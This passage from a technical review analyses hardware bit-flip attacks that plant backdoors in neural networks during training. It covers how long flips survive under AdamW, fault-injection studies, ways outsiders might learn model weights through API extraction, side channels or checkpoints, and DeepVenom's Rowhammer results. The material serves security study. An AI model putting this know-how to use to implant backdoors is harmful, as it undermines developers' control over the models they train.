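Even if the right bit flips at the right time, a flip in the working copy lasts for at most one step, because the program then writes a new working copy from the master weights. The flip can affect the master weights only through that step's gradients.

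The optimizer limits the size of that trace. For each weight, AdamW, the usual version of Adam, computes

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

w ← w − η × (m / √v + λ × w)

leaving out some small corrections. Here g is the gradient, m a running average of recent gradients, v a running average of their squares, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay, which pulls every weight slowly towards zero. The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how long the averages last, and common values are 0.9 and 0.999.

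Because AdamW divides m by √v, a huge gradient does not produce a huge update. With these settings, a single gradient that is far larger than all the others moves the weight by about three times the learning rate immediately, and by about 32 times the learning rate in total as m decays over the following steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the total is about 0.0003, compared with the 0.06 that a flip from 0.02 to 0.08 would add. A distorted gradient could affect many weights this way, but it would not produce the particular set of changes that the attacker planned.

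This overwriting has one exception, which occurs in reinforcement learning. The machines that generate text hold another copy of the weights, and the methods of Miahi and Belilovsky and of Hu and colleagues send those machines only the values that have changed. An error in that copy would remain until the corrupted weight next changes or the system sends a full copy. The error would not enter the master weights, so it could influence the finished model only indirectly, by changing the text the model then trains on.

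### A flip in the master weights

If the flip is in a master weight, the optimizer has no record of the original value. It adds its next small update to 0.08 and writes the result, still about 0.08, into the next working copy. Two processes can bring the weight back down.

The gradient is the faster one. Going from 0.08 back to 0.02 takes 6,000 updates of 0.00001 if they all point downwards. Weight decay is much slower. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, each step multiplies the weight by

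1 − 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.999999

and it takes about 690,000 steps to halve it. Weight decay alone would need two halvings to reach 0.02, or nearly 1.4 million steps. Higher learning rates shorten both processes, as the table shows for updates equal to the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Updates in one direction from 0.08 to 0.02 | Steps for a weight decay of 0.1 to halve the weight |
|---|---|---|
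| 0.000001 | 60,000 | 6.9 million |
| 0.00001 | 6,000 | 690,000 |
| 0.0002 | 300 | 35,000 |

A high learning rate, which makes bits go stale quickly in pre-training, therefore also lets training repair a flip quickly. In reinforcement learning, a flip could easily outlast the run. Miahi and Belilovsky trained for only 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. Steady updates would move the flipped weight by about 0.0012 in that time, which is 2% of the way back to its original value.

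In the extreme case, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.02 into about 7 × 10^36. Neighbouring FP32 numbers are so far apart at that size that rounding erases ordinary updates. Weight decay would have to halve the weight 128 times to undo the flip, which would take about 89 million steps at the rate above. The network would stop working long before then, and the developer would normally return to an earlier saved version.

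### When the gradient pushes back

The 6,000 updates assume that the gradient consistently points the weight back towards its old value. But the gradient lowers the loss on the current training data, and it has no connection to the old value as such. For a moderate change, the gradient after the flip is approximately

old gradient + curvature × change in the weight

where the curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as this weight moves. If the clean data is sensitive to the weight, the curvature is large, and the flip produces a steady push in the right direction. If the clean data hardly depends on the weight, there is almost no push. A weight whose input is zero for every training example receives a gradient of exactly zero, and once the running average of earlier gradients has faded, only weight decay acts on it.

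AdamW complicates this because dividing by √v removes the size of the gradient. Even a tiny gradient can move the weight by nearly the full learning rate per step if it is the same in every batch. Variation between batches slows the weight down. If the steady part of the gradient is only a hundredth of its typical size, the weight moves back by about a hundredth of the learning rate per step and takes 600,000 steps to return instead of 6,000.

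The less a backdoor affects the clean loss, the less clean training does to remove it. This helps attackers, who want to leave clean accuracy unchanged. Many published backdoors do lower it noticeably, however. TBT's 84 flips lowered clean accuracy by almost ten percentage points, so continued training on clean images would work against at least some of them.

Training can also repair the damage without changing the flipped weight. If 0.08 makes a neuron's signal too strong, the optimizer can weaken the connections that carry it onwards, and accuracy recovers while the bit stays flipped. In the same way, a backdoor can fade while all its bits remain flipped, as Cai and colleagues observed.

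Training without FP32 master weights weakens the correction further. Near 0.08, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0005 apart, and an update smaller than about half that gap is lost to rounding. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* found that rounding erased between 96% and 99.95% of updates at a learning rate of 0.00001. It also erased weight decay in the training software the paper examined. A weight flipped to 0.08 could then stay there for the rest of the run. An attacker who knew the starting weights would also know most of the current ones, so this kind of fine-tuning offers little protection before or after the flip.

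In another set-up, every device keeps its own full set of master weights. The training program averages the gradients across devices and applies the same update to each. If a bit flips on one device, that device's weight stays about 0.06 above the others, and only weight decay narrows the gap. In a group of 1,000 devices, the corrupted one contributes a thousandth of the average gradient, so the gradient only weakly corrects the flipped weight. Whether the flip reaches the finished model depends on which device's weights the developer saves. Altenbernd and colleagues mention an earlier recommendation to compare checksums of the weights and optimizer state across devices, which would reveal such a mismatch.

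### Random faults in training

Hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Like an attacker, researchers who study it in model training want to know whether a small error survives, but the errors they study are random.

*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (2023), a University of Chicago dissertation, reports the largest set of experiments, with more than 2.9 million runs, mostly on image classifiers. Each run simulated a bit flip lasting one clock cycle in the circuits of an AI accelerator, then continued training. Depending on the network, 82.3% to 90.3% of the faults had no significant effect on final accuracy. Many runs ended slightly more accurate than the fault-free run. The remaining faults produced infinite or invalid values, or reduced accuracy, often for a long time.

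The long-lasting cases support the arithmetic for master weights. They occurred when the fault put very large numbers into state that carries over from step to step, such as the optimizer's running averages. In some runs the weights became very large, and the optimizer reduced them so slowly that accuracy stayed low for a long time. But these values were far larger than a backdoor would need, and they visibly damaged the network.

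Altenbernd and colleagues tested language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. They flipped a bit in the input to selected matrix multiplications and restored it immediately afterwards, so the error lasted only for that calculation. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. They also varied how often faults occurred in the smallest model, and rare faults did it no lasting harm.

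| Share of steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| No faults | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

The optimizer evidently recovers when faults are far enough apart. A longer stress test introduced a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting up to five steps. On average, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. Faults in the backward pass did much more harm than faults in the forward pass because they corrupt the gradients directly. A flip in the working copy is more like these temporary errors than a change to a master weight, and the results fit the expectation that it would usually affect the loss only slightly and briefly.

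In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real hardware faults using 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for producing wrong results. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both. The errors changed the gradients by at most 5.1% of their overall size, and the pre-training loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors until step 450, and its weights then drifted from those of its healthy partner about as fast as on machines with many more errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only trigger the drift, and that the training process determines how fast it grows.

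A flip that survives will also change how the other weights train, so the rest of the network will differ from what it would have been without the flip. If an attacker tried to track the weights by training an identical copy, a single small discrepancy would stop the two sets of weights from matching exactly, although their sign and exponent bits might still agree for a long time.

In fine-tuning, the drift was usually harmless. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines, and the models' answers differed no more than they would after reshuffling the training data. But on one machine the loss jumped suddenly near the end of a run, and the resulting model scored 0% on its test. Similar jumps came earlier on two other machines, and training had time to recover. The timing of an error can therefore matter as much as its size. This also applies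 to deliberate flips, since a flip shortly before the developer saves the final weights leaves training little time to undo it.

*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, used 12 faulty machines to test which conditions make training sensitive to faults. In a stable run with a learning rate of 0.0005, the final loss rose by at most 0.17%. With a learning rate ten times higher, five machines ended with a clearly worse loss, and training on one of them broke down. At the higher rate, the faults did almost no harm when training started from a model saved on a healthy machine after the first 2,000 steps. Training was most fragile early on, while the learning rate was still rising. Most chosen bits would also go stale quickly in that phase, so an early flip may be more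 likely to disrupt the run than to implant a specific behaviour.

An error that barely affects the loss at first can still persist. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, flipped random bits in the intermediate results of two small language models at 1% of the training steps. Errors in most parts of the network caused large jumps in the loss that later steps evened out. Errors in the queries and keys, the values that determine how strongly each word draws on the others, hardly showed at first but led to the largest deviations at the end. These deviations were measured against the variation between fault-free runs, which was below 0.0005 at the final step, so even a deviation well outside that variation could be tiny.

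### Random faults and chosen bits

These experiments leave the central case largely untested. Altenbernd and colleagues restored every flipped bit immediately, and Xia and colleagues state that they did not modify the weights or the optimizer state. The claim that a moderate flip in a master weight persists for thousands of steps therefore rests mainly on the update formula. The formula is simple enough to make the claim credible, but how fast the gradient would move the weight back is a guess until someone measures it. The researchers also judged the damage by loss, accuracy and changes in the weights, and none of them tested a trigger, so they would have counted a run with a working backdoor and normal clean accuracy as unharmed.

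Even a direct test with random flips in the master weights would reveal little about chosen flips. A test with 100 random flips in ResNet-18 has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of hitting any of the 13 bits that Rakin and colleagues chose, and it would almost always miss the other harmful sets of bits too.

Averages can also hide individual bits that do serious damage when flipped. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that each flipped about three in every 10,000 bits at random in a finished language model with 125 million 8-bit weights. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 ruined its ability to predict text, and a single flipped bit could cause the damage. An attacker who can read the weights can search for such a bit directly, whereas a random test finds it only by luck. The high survival rates in the fault experiments are therefore good evidence that training tolerates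 random flips, but much weaker evidence that it would tolerate flips chosen with knowledge of the weights.

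## Theory and extraction studies: can an outsider replace undisclosed weights?

An attacker who cannot read the victim's weights has to run the bit search on a stand-in, such as a substitute model trained from scratch, weights extracted from the victim's outputs or hardware, or an earlier version of the same model.

How much an outsider knows at the start depends on the developer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware or training method, and that Google withheld similar details about PaLM 2. Secrecy about weights has continued, and Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, describes production language models as available only through APIs, the interfaces through which customers send text and receive answers. Other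 developers publish the weights of finished models, such as the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and anyone who downloads them also learns the architecture. Such a release gives an outsider the result of a training run and a possible starting point for later runs, but not the weights at intermediate stages of training.

### A substitute trained from scratch

An attacker who knows the architecture and has the same data and enough compute may be able to train a substitute that performs as well as the victim. That substitute may still be useless for choosing which bits to flip, because many different arrangements of weights can store the same function.

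Take a network with one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight, applies a simple function σ, and passes the result on through a second weight:

output = 0.5 × σ(0.02 × x) + 0.1 × σ(−0.3 × x)

Swapping the two units changes only the order of the sum, so the output stays the same for every x. But the first position in memory now holds −0.3 instead of 0.02. An attacker had planned to raise 0.02 to 0.32 by flipping the third-lowest exponent bit there. In −0.3 that bit is already 1, so flipping it gives about −0.019.

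This is permutation symmetry. In a larger network, a matrix W₁ holds the weights going into a hidden layer, a list b₁ holds the constants each unit adds, and W₂ holds the weights coming out. For any reordering P of the units, the changes

W₁ → P W₁, b₁ → P b₁, W₂ → W₂ Pᵀ

leave the function as it was. A layer with n units has n! orderings, which for 4,096 units is more than 10^13,000. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^35,160 equivalent arrangements for VGG-16 and 10^55,109 for ResNet-50, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

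Only the random seed determines which of these arrangements a training run reaches. Every unit in a layer draws its starting weights from the same distribution, and the usual optimizers apply the same update rule to every unit, so no ordering is more likely than another. The victim's data doesn't help an attacker, because every ordering fits it equally well. In a layer of 4,096 units, a particular unit has a 1 in 4,096 chance of sitting at the same position in both models. For two particular units the chance is about 1 in 17 million, and a backdoor usually needs more than two. The order of the outputs is fixed, so an attacker would still know which last-layer weights feed the target class, but not which neuron each weight belongs to.

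In many networks, units can be rescaled as well as reordered without changing the output. These networks use a σ that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so halving all the weights coming out of a unit cancels the effect of doubling all the weights going in. This rescaling raises the exponent of every incoming weight by one and lowers the exponent of every outgoing weight by one, which flips the lowest exponent bit of each. Ainsworth and colleagues mention this kind of rescaling but did not study how it interacts with training.

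Their main result is more encouraging for an attacker. After reordering the units of one ResNet to match another trained independently, they could average the two without any rise in the loss, provided the networks were wide enough. On ImageNet, reordering removed 67% of the rise. Independently trained networks may therefore be much more alike than they look before reordering. The researchers developed three ways to find the right order: comparing the weights, comparing how the units respond to the same inputs, and a slower method that refines the order through training. Comparing the weights takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

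An outsider cannot exploit that likeness, because all three methods of finding the reordering that makes the substitute useful require the weights or internal signals of both networks, including the victim's. Even a well-aligned pair may still differ in individual bits, since Ainsworth and colleagues measured how well blends of the two networks worked, not whether individual weights were equal.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing a substitute directly. Its test checks whether two language models began from the same random weights. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once. If the models share a starting point, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Otherwise the pairs are in random order.

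As a control, they trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models on the same dataset, but from different random weights and with the data in a different order. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A match at least as good as the one they found would occur by chance between 64% and 82% of the time, so the positions showed no sign of corresponding. An attacker who trained a substitute this way would have to know the victim's architecture, data and training method, which is far more than an outsider can expect to know. Eighteen billion tokens is a short run for a modern model, but there is no reason to expect longer training to make the two orderings converge.

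### Models that share a starting point

If two models start from the same weights, their units begin in the same order, and how much the models differ later depends on how training changes each one.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of a network, trained them with the data in different orders, and then blended the results:

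blend = (1 − α) × weights of copy 1 + α × weights of copy 2

They tried 30 values of α from 0 to 1 and recorded the highest error. They call the network stable if that error is within two percentage points of the average error of the two copies. When the copies split at the very start of training, only the smallest of their image classifiers was stable, and the error of some blends of the larger ones rose to that of random guessing. A leaked random seed would therefore probably not give an outsider a usable copy of a larger network unless the order of the training data leaked as well.

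When the copies split later, they ended up in the same region. ResNet-20 reached this stability after 3% of its training, VGG-16 after 1.5%, Inception-v3 after 16% and ResNet-50 after 20%. An outsider who obtained a copy after that point could continue training it and expect it to stay in the same region as the victim's model.

Fine-tuned models behave similarly. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained classifiers on chest X-rays and three sets of pictures, starting some from ImageNet-pre-trained weights and others from random weights. They measured the distance between two models as the Euclidean distance between their weights.

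| Training images | Two fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned model and its starting point | Two models trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |

On the three sets of pictures, two fine-tuned models are about a quarter as far apart as two models trained from random weights. The public starting model is also slightly closer to the victim there than a second fine-tuned model is, but on the X-rays the second fine-tuned model was closer. Fine-tuning a substitute therefore doesn't necessarily bring an attacker closer to the victim's individual weights than using the public weights unchanged, although it may still make the substitute behave more like the victim.

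The models are close only in relative terms. ResNet-50, for which Neyshabur and colleagues also compared the models' internal signals, has roughly 25 million weights. Spread evenly, a distance of 200 is a typical difference of 0.04 per weight, which is large enough to change the exponent of a weight of 0.02. The differences are probably uneven, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that they grow towards the later layers. This hurts a last-layer attack like TBT, even when the developer keeps that layer instead of replacing it.

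*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) fine-tuned language models from the same starting weights and found that they could settle in a few separate regions instead of one. When it applied the reordering methods from *Git Re-Basin*, the best match left the units in their original order. The models had therefore learned different ways to solve the task without their units changing places.

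That order can persist through a great deal of training. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 and had trained on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Its units still matched Llama 2's far more closely than chance could explain. The test compares whole units, each with thousands of weights, so it can succeed even if many individual bits have changed.

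### Extraction through the API

An attacker might try to calculate the victim model's weights from its answers rather than train an imitation. The best-known attack of this kind on production language models, by Carlini and colleagues, recovers the last layer.

A language model ends with a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, which it multiplies by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. One LLaMA model has an h of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Although each answer consists of 32,000 scores, only 4,096 numbers went into it, so after a little more than 4,096 different prompts, every new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. Counting how many independent lists there are reveals h. A standard matrix decomposition of the collected scores then gives

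recovered matrix = W × G

where G is an unknown matrix with h rows and h columns. The APIs did not return full lists of scores, so Carlini and colleagues reconstructed them from many queries that shifted the scores of chosen tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layer of two of its older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. OpenAI confirmed their hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden size, which they did not publish, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

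This result is of little use for a bit-flip attack because G is unknown, so each recovered number is a mixture of up to h true weights. Carlini and colleagues show that the ambiguity can in principle be narrowed to a rotation, but even a rotation changes the bits. For example, rotating the pair of weights (0.02, 0.01) by 45 degrees gives about (0.007, 0.021), and the model's outputs stay the same if the hidden state rotates too. Carlini and colleagues also prove that outputs alone cannot determine W exactly in models of the usual design. With the correct G, the remaining error for ada would be about 0.0005 per weight, or four steps between neighbouring BF16 values near 0.02. That would often be accurate enough to give the exponent but not the lower bits.

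The last layer also holds only a small share of a model's weights, less than 2% in the LLaMA model (131 million of about 7 billion). The bit search needs gradients that pass through many layers, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract weights below the last one. Khilar argues that a better technique would not solve this, because different weights below the last layer can produce identical outputs. In a toy network whose inputs varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting the output. Khilar does not claim to have proved the same for real models, which are far more complicated. Work on the inner layers continues, as in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026).

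A model fine-tuned from a public model is an easier target. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, lists an attack that recovers a newly trained classification layer when the attacker already knows the pre-trained layers beneath it. This works only if the developer left those layers unchanged or nearly unchanged.

Providers have since closed much of this route. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries that work relied on. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave customers token probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

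More basically, the public normally has no API for a model in mid-training. Recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries, and the model stayed the same throughout. Customers can query an earlier release, but they would extract only part of an old model.

### Reading weights from hardware

Physical signals can reveal weights that the outputs do not. A processor's power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles, so an attacker who knows the inputs can calculate the power pattern that each possible weight would produce and look for the one that best matches the measurements. This works well against encryption keys. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested whether it works for all the layers of a trained network by simulating an attacker with noise-free measurements.

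| Target | Recordings needed without noise |
|---|---|
| AES encryption key | fewer than 10 |
| Simple image classifier, 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, 21 layers | more than 200,000 |

The number of recordings needed to build a copy of a network with the original's accuracy grows exponentially with depth, because errors in early layers carry over and the signals vary less in deep ones. Recovering the exact weights is even harder. When a program adds a small number to a large one, rounding can make the small number disappear, so several candidate weights produce identical sums and identical power use. With realistic noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed more than ten million recordings for the first layer alone, and they call fully recovering exact weights in realistic conditions "an open challenge".

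A large training step runs many examples through the same weights, so a shortage of recordings might not be the attacker's main difficulty. But the attacker would need to know those examples and take measurements close to thousands of devices. *Kraken* (2026) reports detecting electromagnetic signals from a language model at a distance, but only as a proof of concept on a single consumer graphics card.

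An attacker can also use Rowhammer to read weights from memory, because whether a susceptible cell flips depends partly on the data stored beside it. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) used this to infer a victim's bits from flips in the attacker's own memory, without altering the victim's data. The victim was an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 11 million fixed weights, running on an ordinary processor on the same machine. After 4,000 rounds, the attacker had read the top bit of more than 90% of the weights and all eight bits of 55% to 63% of them.

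Collecting all the bits that this method could reach took 17.3 days, and concentrating on the top bits took 10.4. The largest model that Altenbernd and colleagues trained took 11.6 seconds per step, so about 129,000 steps would pass in 17.3 days. The attacker's bits would come from many different moments in training, and the resulting copy might not resemble the model at any one of them. The mismatch would be smaller at a low learning rate, but a language model with 7 billion weights is hundreds of times larger than the ResNet-18 and would probably take longer to copy.

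*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a more direct way to read a model's weights. The attacker shares a graphics processor with the victim, uses Rowhammer to gain extra privileges, and can then read the processor's memory. In the experiment, the attacker dumped the weights of running language models with about 7 billion weights each and compared simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each layer's weights, with those of public models. Fine-tuned models matched their own family with a similarity above 0.99, so an attacker could tell which public model the victim had started from. These models were answering queries with fixed weights, not training. In a sharded training run, the attacker would also find only one shard stored permanently on each device.

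### Old checkpoints and public starting weights

A checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in the same run, avoids most of these problems. It has every layer and keeps the victim's ordering and scaling of units. A public model works just as well if the victim's developer is continuing to train it. These are the strongest cases for an attacker because the copy differs from the victim's current weights only by the training done since.

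The learning rate mainly determines how quickly that difference matters. By the earlier arithmetic, steady updates could change the exponent of a weight of 0.02 within minutes in pre-training, but would need about 14 hours in reinforcement learning if each step took as long. A week-old checkpoint from early pre-training would be a poor guide to individual bits, but a public model could remain a good guide through an entire reinforcement learning run.

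Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, so late checkpoints go out of date more slowly. Training also has little time left by then to repair a flipped bit. Both effects favour an attacker who has a recent copy of the weights at that stage.

An attacker who knows the bits may still not know what flipping them would do. The results of Frankle and colleagues suggest that a checkpoint taken after the unstable early phase stays in the same region as the final model, but they tested blends of whole networks, not flips. Blending moves all the weights together between two working solutions, while a flip makes one abrupt change whose effect may depend on details that blending averages out. Cai and colleagues ran a more direct test in *DeepVenom* for models fine-tuned from public weights, using substitute models.

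The attacker also has to know which public model the run started from, and outputs are a poor guide. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs differed more from those of CodeLlama, which descends from it, than from those of the original LLaMA, which was trained independently. But many developers name their starting model, and secret weights also leak. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B. Even before the leak, an outsider who guessed this origin could have downloaded Llama 2 70B, whose units were in the same order as Miqu-70B's.

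### When the attacker can already read the weights

An attacker who can read the live weights of a training run might seem to have no use for bit flips. Someone with administrator access can usually edit the training program or a saved checkpoint instead, as an insider could. An attacker who wants the model for its commercial value can keep a copy of the weights.

An attacker who only wants to fool a finished model may not need to alter it either. Rakin and colleagues used weights they had read from memory to train a substitute ResNet-18, then used the substitute to design slightly altered images that the victim would misclassify. The victim's accuracy was 1.9% on those images, compared with 62.6% on images designed with a substitute that had only the right architecture. The attack required no write access, and the substitute did not need to match the victim bit for bit.

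But an attacker who can read the weights can't necessarily change them. A stolen backup, a leaked checkpoint or a recording of power use provides information but no control over the training run. *DeepSteal* does not give the attacker permission to write to the victim's memory either. Bit flips could be the only way for such an attacker to use what they have learned to put a backdoor in the final model. Altered images cannot fully replace a backdoor, because the attacker has to design them for the model as it is, whereas a backdoor responds to a trigger the attacker has planted.

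The objection is therefore convincing for attackers with broad access to the training system, but weak for those who can only read the weights. They still need a copy recent enough for the chosen bits to have the planned effect, and a way to reach the memory that holds those bits. *DeepSteal* combined reading and hammering on one machine, but took days to read a small network that was not changing. A stolen checkpoint is much faster to use, but the thief may have no program running on the machines that train the model.

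## Attack experiments during fine-tuning: the failed transfer and DeepVenom

Fine-tuning from a public model gives an outsider the best chance of choosing useful bits, because the attacker and the victim start from the same weights. *DeepVenom* (Cai et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) tested how much this helps. The victims downloaded image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer with a randomly initialized one, and trained all the layers on a smaller set of images. The attacker knew the public model and the victim's task, but could not see the victim's weights once training began.

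### The failed transfer

In an appendix, Cai and colleagues tested whether existing attacks would work in this setting. The attacker fine-tuned a substitute, used TBT and ProFlip to plan flips against a snapshot of it, then made the same flips in the victim. To give both methods the best chance, the researchers made the flips at the end of fine-tuning, when no further training could erode the backdoor. They attacked ten victims for each combination of method and network. The networks were ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and ViT, a classifier with the same kind of architecture as language models, trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

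| Method and network | Success on substitute | Success on victim, trigger only | Success on victim, trigger and flips | Flips that could be applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT, ViT | 93.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 51.8% |
| ProFlip, ViT | 94.1% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 60.4% |
| TBT, ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 51.1% | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| ProFlip, ResNet-18 | 95.5% | 44.6% | 57.6% | 53.0% |

Each planned flip has a direction, so it can't be made if the victim's bit already holds the new value. The last column shows that this happened in 40% to 49% of cases, so the attacker's plans were little better than guesses about the victim's bits. TBT changes only the last layer, and the victim's last layer had started from its own random values. ProFlip's search also depends on that layer. A bit that can't be flipped already has the value the attacker wanted, but the weight's other bits are different, so the weight still doesn't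 match the plan.

On ViT, both backdoors disappeared almost completely, given that a random guess among 100 classes is right 1% of the time. The ResNet-18 results were better, mostly because of the trigger. The attacker had designed this patch to activate particular neurons in the earlier layers, which the attacker's and victim's models had both taken from the same public model. The patch therefore activated the victim's neurons too, and often pushed the image into the target class without any flips. It covered almost 10% of the image for ResNet-18 but only about 0.5% for ViT, which probably explains much of the difference between their results.

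Adding TBT's flips lowered the average success rate on ResNet-18 by about three points, well within the variation between victims. ProFlip's flips raised it by 13 points. Cai and colleagues call the influence of the flips trivial in both cases. That may be slightly unfair to ProFlip, because a 13-point gap over ten runs is unlikely to be chance, but its success rate was still far below the 95.5% it achieved on the substitute. The researchers were comparing these methods with their own, but the failure is easy to explain and occurred under conditions that favoured the attacker.

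### Which bits fine-tuning leaves alone

Cai and colleagues also compared every bit of the same two networks' FP32 weights before and after fine-tuning. Roughly half of the mantissa bits had changed, about as many as random replacement would change. In the exponent, a 0 in any of the three lowest bits or in the highest bit rarely became a 1. The sign bits also rarely changed.

This matches the earlier arithmetic for a single weight. Fine-tuning ResNet-18 took about 7,800 steps. At the victim's usual learning rate of 0.00002, a weight could have moved by about 0.16 if every update had pushed it in the same direction, enough to change a typical weight's exponent several times over. Most exponents did not change, so the updates must have largely cancelled out.

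The attacker needs bits that are useful to flip as well as stable. Flipping the highest exponent bit broke the training run, and Cai and colleagues judged that flipping a sign bit changes a weight too little. They chose the three lowest exponent bits. Changing one of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2, 4 or 16, regardless of its mantissa, so the attacker can plan the change without knowing the exact weight, as long as the chosen bit is still 0.

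### What DeepVenom changes

DeepVenom limits its search to those three bits and no longer depends on the victim's last layer. It targets the features, the values that the last layer receives from the neurons in the layer before it. Some of these neurons respond much more strongly to images of the target class than to other images. The attacker selects 20 to 100 of them, designs a trigger that activates them, and searches the earlier layers for flips that strengthen the effect. In a victim that has learned the task, strong responses from these neurons will normally raise the target class's score, whatever the exact last-layer weights are.

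The search uses gradients and trial flips, as in earlier attacks, but it minimizes a different sum:

loss = (difference between the chosen neurons' response to the trigger and their target value) + (loss on clean images)

The neurons that best represent a class can differ between two fine-tuned models, even if both started from the same weights. The attacker therefore trains five substitutes, each with a different random last layer, and designs one trigger for all of them. From the bits that can flip in all five, the attacker picks the one that most reduces the substitutes' average loss. The substitutes differ from one another much as they differ from the victim, so a flip that works in all of them has a good chance of working in the victim too. Cai and colleagues report that using five substitutes instead of one raised the success rate on the victim by an average of 12%, but they do not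 give the individual results.

The attack also has several rounds. After planning the first flips, the attacker continues to fine-tune the substitutes and adds more flips whenever training has weakened the backdoor. The attacker then carries out the resulting schedule of flips on the victim without being able to check whether they are working.

### Results on real memory

Cai and colleagues carried out the attack with Rowhammer on two ordinary computers, one with DDR3 memory and one with the newer DDR4. They tested five combinations of network and dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs), SVHN (house numbers) and EuroSat (satellite images).

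| Network and dataset | Flips | Success, trigger only | Success, trigger and flips | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, GTSRB | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSat | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
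| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 85.8% | 85.5% |

DeepVenom's average attack success rate was 97.8%, and close to 100% of its planned flips could be applied, compared with 51% to 60% for TBT and ProFlip. The flips contributed most on ViT, where the trigger alone did almost nothing. On the three ResNets, the trigger alone succeeded about half the time. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the victim could not have detected the attack by monitoring accuracy.

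These results show that an outsider can plant a backdoor through bit flips without reading the weights of the model in training. However, for each row, the attacker ran the search once and applied the resulting plan to ten victims, so the results show that one plan works on many victims, but not how often a search produces a good plan. The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was also a weak classifier, with a clean accuracy of about 80%, compared with nearly 92% for the one in TBT on the same dataset before the attack.

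The experiments also confirm that flips must hit the lasting copy of the weights. Cai and colleagues found that flips had no persistent effect on values that the training program kept in temporary memory and reset at every step. They therefore targeted the FP32 weights that the optimizer updates in place. These runs had no separate BF16 working copy, but the FP32 weights played the same role as the master weights in a large training run.

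### How training erodes the backdoor

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues made only the first round of flips, halfway through fine-tuning for most of the networks, and let training continue. On the four networks other than ViT, the success rate was high immediately after the flips but then declined, ending at 51.5% on VGG-16 and 36.5% on ResNet-50. The final trigger achieved 58.6% on ResNet-50 without any flips, so the flips may have been contributing nothing by the end of fine-tuning. The two ResNet-50 figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the single-round test may have used an earlier trigger.

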